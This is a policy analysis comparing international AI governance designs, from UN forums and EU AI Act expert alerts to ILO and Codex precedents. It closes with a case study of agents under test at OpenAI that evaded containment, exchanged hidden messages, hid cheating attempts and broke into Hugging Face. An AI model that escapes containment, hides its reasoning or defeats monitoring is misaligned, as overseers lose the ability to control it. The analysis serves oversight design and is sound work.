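Red lines are a better test of outside influence, because civil society groups made a detailed request while the co-chairs were still working on the summary. At the end of July, five coalitions published Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. They wanted the summary to include bans on several uses of AI. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists these uses as mass surveillance using biometric data, social scoring, manipulative design, the use of lethal force, and systems that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse.

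None of these bans is among the four areas of convergence. The Dialogue's mandate excluded military uses of lethal force, but it would have allowed the co-chairs to include bans on social scoring or manipulative design.

Specific proposals from governments also lost their detail. Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House thinks countries could achieve through shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. The fourth area of convergence mentions only "interoperable approaches". With 163 delegations, the co-chairs may have kept mostly what nobody would dispute. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as a basic difficulty with the format, because including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder.

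Human rights fared better than red lines, becoming the third area of convergence. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the Group of 77 and China didn't mention human rights in their joint statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye in theirs. But civil society groups, the European Union, Australia and Uruguay had all pressed for the subject, and the Assembly had already put it on the list of subjects. Outside groups may have kept human rights prominent, but many governments wanted the same thing.

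People who submitted views to the Dialogue can't easily find out what happened to their submissions. According to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), participants at a follow-up meeting in Geneva were still asking for more transparency about how the agenda and the inputs were shaped. The co-chairs attended that meeting and answered questions. The five coalitions have asked the organisers of the second session to consult people at the IGF.

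### Three other negotiations

Other recent negotiations gave outside groups different kinds of access:

| Negotiation | Access for outside groups | A demand they made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSIS review, 2025 | Comments on published drafts | A permanent IGF | Governments agreed |
| UN cybersecurity talks, 2021–2025 | Attendance, unless a government objected | No veto by a single government over who attends | Governments kept the veto |
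| Council of Europe AI convention, 2022–2024 | Full committee meetings, but not the drafting group | The same duties for companies as for public bodies | Each country can choose |

In the WSIS review, the ambassadors of Kenya and Albania published drafts and collected comments on them. Many companies, engineers and civil society groups wanted governments to make the IGF permanent. The first full draft, which followed a June 2025 paper on possible elements, came out at the end of August and already included permanent status. Governments kept that provision in the resolution they adopted on 17 December.

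The demand that outside groups appear to have won had advantages that most demands lack. Many governments supported it, so the ambassadors could include it early without much risk, and it required no government to change its own laws. Outside groups had less success with the more expensive half of their request, secure funding, which governments put off by asking for a proposal.

The timing suggests that outside groups have their best chance to influence the text before governments start negotiating its wording. By December, governments were reopening dozens of paragraphs and settling them among themselves, and an organisation with a good objection needed a delegation willing to raise it. For the Dialogue, the months before May 2027 are therefore more useful to outside groups than the two-day session.

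### How one government can exclude an organisation

The UN's 2021–2025 cybersecurity talks dealt with how states should behave in cyberspace. Non-profit organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council could attend. Anyone else had to apply, and a single government could keep an applicant out by objecting, without having to give its reasons in public.

In 2022 Russia blocked more than two dozen organisations, including Microsoft, from addressing governments in the formal sessions, and Ukraine blocked several others. The blocked organisations could still publish their views or speak to the chair at informal meetings. Governments lost a well-informed witness in Microsoft, which makes software that attackers often target and has staff who track hacking groups.

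The case shows that participation rules do not always favour big companies. Companies cannot obtain consultative status, so they have to use the route that a single government can block. An established charity may therefore have more secure access than one of the world's richest firms, though a new charity can be blocked in the same way as Microsoft.

In July 2025 governments agreed to replace the talks with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Canada and Chile led a group of governments that wanted to make exclusions harder, and many civil society groups supported them. But the decision required consensus, so governments that valued their veto over applicants could block the change. Accredited organisations can attend the main sessions and speak, but the Mechanism accepts applicants without consultative status only if no government objects.

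The resolution that created the Global Dialogue has no comparable veto. It opens the Dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders" without defining "relevant", which leaves the organisers some discretion over registration. Governments could try to add a veto when they decide in 2027 whether to renew the Dialogue, perhaps as a condition of renewal. Companies and civil society groups would share an interest in opposing it.

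### Who was outside the room in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, negotiated a convention on AI with the European Union and several non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Companies, academics and civil society groups could attend full meetings of the negotiating committee as observers. But in January 2023 the committee moved the drafting to a group that only potential parties to the convention could join. Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, reported at the time that the United States had asked for this because it didn't want outsiders to see its negotiating position.

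Civil society groups could still comment on the committee's published drafts. They wanted the convention to cover companies as strictly as public authorities. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted a weaker version in May 2024. It requires countries to address the risks from private companies, but each country can either apply the convention's main duties to those companies or take "other appropriate measures".

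Companies had no seats in the drafting group either, but the United States and some other governments had argued for limiting the convention to public bodies. Exclusion from the drafting therefore doesn't affect all outside groups equally. A company loses little if a government in the drafting group already shares its position, while a civil society group whose own government disagrees with it may have nobody to speak for it.

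Similarly, at the Global Dialogue, White House adviser Katie Strickland, speaking for the United States, said that companies often understand AI development better than governments do and called for industry to be a full partner, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, then made his own case, so a trade association seeking more influence for its members had both a government and a company president speaking for it.

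### Executives beside heads of state

The AI for Good Global Commission offers companies closer contact with political leaders than the Dialogue does. Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU's secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched it on 2 July 2026. Other members include the leaders of Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. The executives include Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy, Anthropic's Jack Clark, Google's James Manyika and Microsoft's Smith.

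The commission first met on 8 July, in the same city as the Dialogue and the day after it ended. Its stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

Critics can argue that the commission is open to capture even if nobody bribes or lies. It gives companies access to leaders who may later have to regulate them, in a group of about 44 people instead of more than 3,000. Its priority of connecting more people and encouraging them to use AI also suits many of its members, because it would create customers for chips, cloud services and models. A president who wants one of these companies to build a data centre may be reluctant to propose rules it dislikes, even if nobody asks for a favour. Companies could then influence policy by keeping attention on projects that everyone likes.

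The commission cannot make rules, though, and its model, the Broadband Commission, has a fairly harmless record. ITU and UNESCO set up the Broadband Commission in 2010, also with a mixture of political leaders, UN officials and executives. It publishes reports and targets, including one that basic broadband in poorer countries should cost less than 2% of average monthly income. If governments and companies meet that target, customers gain, and telecoms companies may gain too by having more of them.

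Interests are less aligned when a rule would delay a model or force a company to reveal a dangerous flaw. The commission would deserve more suspicion if it moved from internet access to safety rules, because executives would be advising heads of state on limits to their own companies' products. Publishing minutes and a list of members' financial interests would help. Chatham House also wants safeguards against "undue corporate influence" if the Dialogue continues to meet alongside ITU's AI for Good summit, as it did in 2026. The 2027 session will instead be held before or after a UN science and technology forum in New York.

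### Why oversight needs developers

The usual reply to the capture argument is that governments can't oversee systems they don't understand. The UN Panel found that developers control most of the information about their own models. Excluding developers from meetings doesn't give governments access to that information.

A hypothetical rule might require developers to report every unauthorised action by an AI agent within 24 hours. An agent that writes software might try to open thousands of files a day without permission. Nearly all of these attempts would be harmless, but regulators would receive far more reports than they could read. An engineer from an AI company could quickly point this out and suggest reporting only attempts to leave a test environment or reach another organisation's computers.

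The same engineer could also suggest a definition that excludes the company's last three accidents. Officials need other participants who can recognise this, such as independent testers, academics, rival developers and former employees. Civil society groups can add evidence from people the systems have harmed, which a developer may not have.

The reply is a good argument for questioning developers and letting them comment on drafts, but it doesn't justify giving them a vote on the rules. An engineer may know better than a minister how often a model fails, but has no special authority to decide how many failures the public should accept. CCIA's request for equal footing was modest because it applied to the Dialogue, where nobody votes. The same request would be much larger in the consultations on common understandings.

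### Paying for the other side to attend

Free registration doesn't cover a flight to Geneva, a hotel during a busy week of conferences, or months of preparation. The Assembly recognised the travel problem in its resolution and encouraged donors to help people from developing countries attend. In the same paragraph, it invited companies to support the Dialogue and the UN Panel, on condition that the UN makes all contributions public. A technology company could therefore help pay for its critics' travel. This would be better than the critics not attending, but a common fund would make it harder for a donor to choose which critics came.

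Aneja and Gupta propose a larger change. They want regular regional meetings with their own funding and the power to influence the Dialogue's priorities, and formal ways for evidence from affected communities to reach its findings. Regional meetings would cut travel costs and let people discuss how AI works in their own languages and public services. The meetings would also produce more submissions, so the co-chairs would need more staff to read them, but the Assembly has told the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue within existing resources.

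## Rules that oblige governments to answer advice

The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue did not have to answer any of the written submissions they received. A duty to respond would still leave the decisions to governments. ICANN's board already has such a duty when it rejects consensus advice from governments.

The EU's AI Act, the constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the law on trade in food put comparable duties on public authorities. These duties differ in how much the authority must do and in what happens if it does nothing.

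### When EU experts can send an alert

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for two years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The EU's conflict-of-interest rules for these experts are stricter than the UN's rules for its Panel. The experts may not be employed by an AI provider, and their declarations of interest are public. The European Commission's membership list includes Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel.

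The experts' strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, an online copy of that part of the Act, they need reason to suspect one of two things:

- The model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- The model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The main condition is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations.

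"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, so the experts don't have to wait for harm to occur. The voting rule is more demanding, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all members, or 31 of 60, for an alert. The alert must also name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give reasons.

### What the Commission must do, and what it can refuse

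The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its enforcement powers. It can demand documents from the developer, test the model, or tell the developer to reduce the risk. In a serious case the Commission can fine the developer or take the model off the market. It can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

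But the Commission doesn't have to do any of this. Article 90 provides only that it "may" use its powers, and the AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons. The two weeks also start only when the alert is complete. If the office asks the experts for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until they supply it.

The experts have a stronger right to an explanation when they ask for documents. A third of them (20 of 60) can authorise a request for information from a developer, such as a safety report, and the AI Office must give reasons if it refuses. But officials might never explain to the experts why they did nothing about a model the experts considered dangerous.

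The public might not even learn that there had been an alert. Under the Commission's regulation, the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material. The list of documents to publish does not mention alerts.

### No known alert by December 2026

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts for a year from August 2025, before it gained its full enforcement powers in August 2026. However, it did not appoint the experts until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

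By the time the experts were in place, AI developers were telling the Commission about the most serious incidents themselves. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. Both developers told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

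On 29 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. The experts held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the incident had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

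The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work but does not mention an alert, so the experts had probably not issued one by the start of December. An unpublished alert is possible.

The experts' first contribution to enforcement was therefore to help officials write better questions. An alert would have added little, because the Commission was already investigating. It would be more useful if officials had missed a risk, or knew about one but were reluctant to act, perhaps for political reasons. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google. An alert from 31 experts would make it harder for the Commission to ignore a risk from an American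 model, especially if the public knew about it.

The law may also have a gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a developer is still testing them. If it does not, the experts could send an alert about such a model and the AI Office would have to evaluate it, but might have no power to act.

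### The forum that cannot send one

The AI Act also created an advisory forum for companies, civil society groups and academics. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. At its meeting on 16 November 2026, the forum elected two co-chairs, one for commercial members and one for the others. The AI Office then presented topics it wanted advice on, and members discussed AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

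Under Article 90, only the scientific panel can send alerts. Members of the forum can warn the AI Office about a model, but their warning doesn't start a two-week deadline. The difference makes sense because a company could otherwise use alerts to cause trouble for a competitor.

The drawback is that when users tell a charity about harm, the charity must first persuade 31 experts. Three members of the scientific panel can ask its chair to seek a public hearing, where the charity could present its evidence, but the chair can refuse.

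### How votes add up at the ILO

Each ILO member state sends four delegates to the annual labour conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so the workers' delegate can vote against their own government. The ILO constitution, as printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), requires two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a convention.

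Suppose 180 countries send full delegations and everyone votes:

| | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 360 | 50% |
| Employers | 180 | 25% |
| Workers | 180 | 25% |
| Needed to adopt a convention | 480 | 66.7% |

If all the governments agree, they still need 120 votes from employers and workers, a third of the votes those two groups hold. The proportion is the same for any number of countries. With *n* full delegations, there are 4*n* votes. Governments have 2*n* and need 8*n*/3, so they are short by 2*n*/3, which is a third of the 2*n* votes that employers and workers hold.

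Governments and workers together have 75% of the votes, so they can adopt a convention that every employer opposes. To block one, employers would need more than a third of the votes cast, which in this example means another 61 votes.

These limits depend on attendance. If all 180 employers stayed away, governments would have 360 of the remaining 540 votes, exactly two-thirds. A government also can't gain a vote by sending only the side it prefers, because under the ILO's constitution an employer or worker delegate sent without the other may speak but not vote.

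In June 2019 the conference adopted a convention on violence and harassment at work by 439 votes to 7, with 30 abstentions. Only 298 votes were needed, because abstentions do not count as votes cast.

### What happens after the conference votes

Every member state must then put the convention before the authority that can make it law, usually its legislature, within a year of the end of the conference, or 18 months in exceptional circumstances. This applies even to countries whose delegates voted against the convention, but the government can advise its legislature to reject it.

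If the legislature refuses, the government has "no further obligation" except to report on the country's law and practice when the ILO asks and to explain what is preventing ratification, according to the text published by the International Labour Office, the ILO's secretariat. The legislature can therefore refuse without a penalty.

The ordinary deadline for the 2019 convention fell in June 2020. Uruguay and Fiji had ratified it by the end of that month, which was enough to bring it into force a year later. About 50 of the ILO's 187 members had ratified it by 2025. The duty can put a convention on the agenda of a legislature that would otherwise have ignored it, but most governments still don't ratify within a few years.

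Some governments do not even submit conventions. Under Article 30 of the ILO's constitution (International Court of Justice, 2023), another member can then complain to the governing body, which reports the failure to the conference if the complaint is justified. The ILO's experts also publish lists of countries with long backlogs, and these lists have included dozens of countries. The main penalty is embarrassment, which does not make every government comply.

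### How voluntary food standards gain legal weight

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization, sets international food standards, such as how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. Its member governments agree on the standards, but no country has to adopt them.

World Trade Organization (WTO) law gives countries a reason to adopt Codex standards anyway. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, governments must base their measures on international standards where these exist, with some exceptions. For food safety, these are the Codex standards. A measure that conforms to an international standard is "deemed to be necessary" to protect health and presumed lawful, according to WTO (2021).

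A training document from CAREC (2015), a programme for economic cooperation in Central Asia, explains that a government can still choose stricter protection, but needs a scientific justification if another country challenges it. If a stricter rule restricts trade, the government must also give its reasons when the exporting country asks for them.

In July 2012, for example, Codex members limited ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, to 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle. A country that applies this limit to imported meat is presumed to comply with WTO rules, but one that bans meat with any trace of the drug gets no such presumption and may have to defend its evidence before a WTO panel.

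Codex members approved the limit by 69 votes to 67. The United States wanted a standard that would help its exporters, while the EU and China wanted to keep their bans. WTO rules require governments to take part in Codex "within the limits of their resources", so those with more money and scientists have an advantage.

Companies have a similar incentive to lobby. A meat exporter that helps secure a lenient Codex standard gains an argument against stricter rules in every WTO member. Consumer groups can gain from a strict standard too, because it protects governments that want strict rules. But companies can more easily afford to attend the technical meetings before a vote, as they can at ICANN.

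A dispute over beef showed the limits of the legal weight of Codex standards. In 1995 Codex members voted 33 to 29 for standards that allowed several growth hormones the EU had banned. WTO judges ruled against the EU in 1998 because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment, but they did not hold that departing from Codex is itself illegal. The EU kept the ban, and the United States and Canada responded with extra tariffs on European goods.

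### Comparing the duties

For food standards, the table shows the duty to explain a rule that another country thinks is restricting its exports.

| | EU qualified alert | ILO convention | Codex standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A vote by 31 of 60 experts | A two-thirds vote of the conference | A request from an exporting country |
| Who must act? | The AI Office | Every member government | The government with the stricter rule |
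| By when? | Two weeks after a complete alert | A year, or 18 months at most | No fixed deadline |
| What must it do? | Evaluate the alert and decide | Put the convention before its legislature | Explain its reasons |
| What follows from silence? | The regulation sets no penalty | A complaint and public criticism | Possibly a WTO case and trade penalties |

The EU sets the shortest deadline, but a government has the most to lose from ignoring a question about food, because an exporter is losing money and the exporter's government can bring a case. Nobody can enforce an answer to an alert about AI in a comparable way. The pressure to answer under the ILO's rules is somewhere in between, since another member can complain but usually has little to gain from it.

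### Using trade law for AI

WTO law already gives legal weight to some AI standards, as it does to Codex standards. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers rules for goods, such as a robot or a medical device that contains AI. If a rule serves an aim such as safety and follows a relevant international standard, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Governments could therefore give an AI testing standard some legal weight by adopting it through an established standards body that is open to all WTO members.

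This would work less well for the most capable models. Customers usually reach these models over the internet, so trade lawyers would probably treat them as services, and WTO law gives international standards less weight for services than for goods. Like the import bans under state certification, it would also have little effect on a model that a developer uses only internally.

Consumer groups would object that a weak standard could discourage governments from adopting stricter rules. They could add that evidence on new AI risks is often limited, which would make stricter rules hard to justify scientifically. Governments that want strict rules could reply that they are already exposed to trade complaints and would be safer with a good standard than with none. That reply depends on the standard being good, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for a lenient one.

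### Borrowing the ILO's duty

The UN General Assembly could not pass a resolution obliging states to put a text before their legislatures, because it can only recommend that they do so. The ILO could use its own submission procedure for a convention on AI at work, such as one on dismissals by automated systems, but not for one on the safety of advanced models in general.

UNESCO's constitution has a broader rule, which requires member states to submit the organization's conventions and recommendations to their national authorities within a year. This duty applied to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and governments could use it again for a text on testing advanced models. It might not apply to the United States, which announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

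Opponents would reasonably object that a year is too long for AI and that legislatures would receive many texts they had no intention of passing. But a legislature that has to consider a text can hold hearings and question developers, which may be useful even if it then refuses to pass it.

The ILO's voting system would be harder to copy. Employers and workers have long-established organisations that can choose delegates, while AI has developers on one side and no obvious single group on the other. Governments would object to sharing votes at all, and civil society groups might object more strongly to giving developers a quarter of them.

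### Adding an alert at the UN

The UN could add an alert procedure more easily. When the General Assembly reviews the UN Panel in 2027, it could let any 21 of the 40 experts send an urgent warning to the Secretary-General, who would have to circulate it within two weeks and call a meeting of governments. This would not need a new treaty, because the Assembly can give instructions to UN officials, but it could only ask governments to attend.

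Some governments already want something similar. In September 2026 the UN Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Uuk reports that Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI and that several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support it. The name is similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up in 2009 without a treaty.

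The United States, which voted against the UN Panel, would probably see an alert as another step towards international control. Bengio's own argument for avoiding recommendations also partly applies. An alert would not tell governments which policy to adopt, but they would fight harder over appointments if 21 experts could summon them to a meeting. Developers would also object that a false alarm could damage a company before anyone had checked the evidence. Letting the company comment in private first would reduce that risk but delay the alert by a few days.

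In the EU, the Commission could strengthen the existing alert system by amending its own regulation to require the AI Office to publish its reasons whenever it closes an alert. The office could leave out details that officials might fear would reveal trade secrets or show attackers a weakness in a model, as the regulation already allows in the experts' published opinions.

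## How each model would handle a serious AI incident

Experts can only send an alert about an incident they know about. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, people outside the two companies learned about it late, and mostly from the companies themselves. The dates are documented well enough to work out what different kinds of oversight body could have known and done.

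### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The dates of OpenAI's internal warnings come from the technical report it published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
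| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a security test were probing the company's internal network |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal system |
| 16 July | The public | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which did not know whose they were |
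| 20 July | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI said its models were responsible |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI gave a full account, and outside evaluators published their own |
| 21 September | Governments at the UN | The UN Panel published a brief on the incident |

OpenAI had its first warning 46 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face's main systems, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 27 June, the staff on call traced the activity to the right test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made some repairs. It restarted its security tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

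Hugging Face worked out what the intruder had done much faster than it identified the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing which model was behind it. One odd clue, which Tom's Hardware attributed to co-founder Thomas Wolf, was that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human thief could sell.

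Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that even AI executives were demanding details from OpenAI. The company promised a technical report but gave no date.

### What an overseer would have needed

Before 16 July, almost all the evidence was inside OpenAI and Hugging Face. To see it, an overseer would have needed either its own staff at OpenAI or a rule requiring the company to report its internal warnings.

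It would also have needed the technical skill to understand that evidence. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined, dpa-AFX reports, far more than a few officials could read. Using AI to read them isn't simple either. When Hugging Face gave its attack records to commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack, so the company had to use an open model on its own machines. An oversight body would need a similar setup in place before an incident.

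The overseer would have had 46 days to act from the first warning, two weeks from the one on 27 June, and six days from the one on 5 July. Once the intrusion had begun, no international committee could have met in time to stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. In these exercises, monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

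Independence from the developer matters because a company that investigates itself decides what to examine and when to publish. OpenAI did bring in outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI could redact the report, although the three say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first warnings in May.

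The remaining requirements concern power. Somebody had to be able to keep the tests from restarting on 7 July, and only OpenAI could. An international body would also have needed authority in the United States, where OpenAI is based, or the US government's help. Without either, it could only have sent the company questions and waited for a reply.

These requirements partly conflict. Many of the people who can understand such an incident work for developers or depend on them for access, which makes it harder to find investigators who are both skilled and independent. Thorough investigations also take time, though METR suggests, according to The Decoder, that a narrow first inquiry could establish basic facts quickly. A full inquiry would need access to the models, complete records of what the agents did, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour.

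### What the UN Panel found

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to the brief's summary, the agents hid their attempts to cheat, and no human directed the individual steps. The Panel calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of a way people could lose control of AI.

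The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio lists three conditions that could lead to it: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. He says all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

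A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge, but the Panel warns that capability can make a conflict of goals worse. A model that is trying to cheat, for example, gets better at cheating as it becomes more capable. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief on this point, along with the Panel's finding that several safeguards failed together, including network isolation, monitoring and response.

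The Panel concluded that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage serious risks and presented their methods as options for governments, but made no recommendations.

The Panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Its summary does not mention that the Panel had direct access to OpenAI's models, records or staff. The brief's account of the incident therefore depends largely on what OpenAI disclosed and what it let METR's team see. Critics had found the same weakness in the Panel's first report.

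That dependence probably explains much of the delay. Of the 67 days, 41 had passed before OpenAI and the outside evaluators published their reports, and the Panel then took another 26. The Panel could have written something in July, but it would have had little more information than newspapers had. The OECD did publish an entry in its public database of AI incidents, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July. Its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, classifies the attack as an AI incident because it caused actual harm, but adds little to the news reports.

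No single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern, which is the brief's most useful point for designing an oversight body. If agents at three companies start misbehaving in the same way, each company may treat it as an isolated fault. The Panel could find the pattern only after all three had published what happened.

### A forum or an evidence panel

A discussion forum would have had only the information reported in the press. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, starting the day after OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal system. Delegates discussed safe AI with no way of knowing about the takeover. Their next session is in May 2027, more than nine months after the disclosure. A forum could meet sooner if its rules allowed emergency sessions. It could also invite OpenAI to explain the incident, but OpenAI could decline.

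Under its present rules, the Panel is non-prescriptive. Its brief gave governments a common account of the incident, but only after the companies had investigated it and OpenAI had announced its own changes. The brief would be more useful for preventing the next incident than for responding to this one, if governments or developers acted on it.

### A board with contracts

An AI board modelled on ICANN could have known more if OpenAI had signed a contract with it that required incident reports. The contract's wording would have determined when OpenAI had to report. A duty to report harm to other organisations would have applied on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If the contract had instead covered any agent that gained administrator control without permission, the duty would have applied on 5 July, six days before the intrusion began.

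The board could then have told OpenAI to keep its tests switched off until an outside engineer had checked them. ICANN normally gives at least 21 days' notice before adopting a major policy, so the AI board would have needed this power in the contract already. If OpenAI refused, the board could threaten to end the contract. But the research model that did most of the damage was never going on sale, so losing a place in a registry might not have worried the team running it.

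Industry directors would bring expertise, but they wouldn't automatically know what was happening at a competitor, as the executives who questioned OpenAI in July discovered. If they received the competitor's confidential reports, they would learn about its unreleased models. The board could exclude competitors from the case, as ICANN excludes directors with a direct financial interest from voting, but it would then lose some of the expertise that is supposed to justify their seats.

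### An alert to a regulator

In the EU, 31 of 60 experts can send the AI Office an alert, and the office then has two weeks to evaluate it. The experts could have started work by 21 July. If they had taken a week to write an alert and win the vote, the AI Office would have had to decide what to do by 11 August. The European Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, so an alert might have saved about 18 days.

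That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, and even an early warning might not have been enough. If the experts had somehow learned about the agents on 27 June and sent an alert the same day, the EU's two-week deadline would have fallen on 11 July, the day the intrusion began. Two weeks is short for a regulator but could be too long when agents are already trying to get out.

The AI Office's powers might also not have covered a model still in testing, and OpenAI had already told the Commission about the incident. An alert would have helped mainly by setting a deadline for officials.

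### Inspectors

Of the five, only a body with inspection powers could have found the problem without relying on OpenAI to report it. The body would have needed staff inside the company or continuous access to its security alerts. Inspectors who visited once a year would probably have missed the problem.

Inspectors with that access could have seen the warning on 27 June and the discovery on 5 July. They could then have ordered OpenAI to keep its tests switched off, if the treaty let them pause development, as one of the 2025 proposals would. The best time to give that order was before OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July.

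Inspectors might also have let the test continue. OpenAI's own staff did so on 27 June, with better access than any inspector would have had. In early July, the people in charge of incident response didn't realise how important the agents' messages to each other were. An outsider with no deadline to meet might have been more cautious, but could also have trusted the company's assurance that it had fixed the fault. Inspectors would therefore have had a real chance to prevent the intrusion, though it's hard to say how good a chance.

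The stronger designs would also have needed the consent of the US government, which rejects international control of AI. The grid leaves out this obstacle, the largest they face, because it assumes that governments or developers had already agreed to each design.

### The five designs compared

Entries marked (J) are judgements about what a body would have done. The others follow from the documented dates or the powers such a body has.

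| Design | What could it have known? | By when? | What could it have required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | What the companies published | 21 July, with no session until May 2027 | Nothing |
| Non-prescriptive panel | Published reports and research | 21 September, when the UN Panel published | Nothing |
| ICANN-type board | What its contracts made OpenAI report (J) | 20 July, or 5 July with a stricter clause (J) | A halt to testing, if OpenAI needed the contract (J) |
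| Expert alert to a regulator | Public facts, then OpenAI's answers to the regulator (J) | 21 July for the facts; a decision by 11 August (J) | Documents, and changes if the law covered models in testing (J) |
| Inspection body | OpenAI's internal warnings and the agents' records (J) | 27 June or 5 July (J) | A halt to testing before the intrusion (J) |

The reporting rule matters about as much as the type of institution. A regulator that received a full report from OpenAI on 5 July would have known as much as an inspector who found the same problem that day. Governments could adopt such a rule without giving foreign inspectors access to a company. But they would have to punish companies that reported late, since a developer can easily persuade itself that a problem is too small to mention.

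The comparison also depends on the details of this incident. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intrusion, there might have been no disclosure on 16 July, and bodies with the three weaker designs could have waited much longer. If the agents had caused serious harm on the first day, even the inspectors would have needed to act in June.

### What governments and developers already provide

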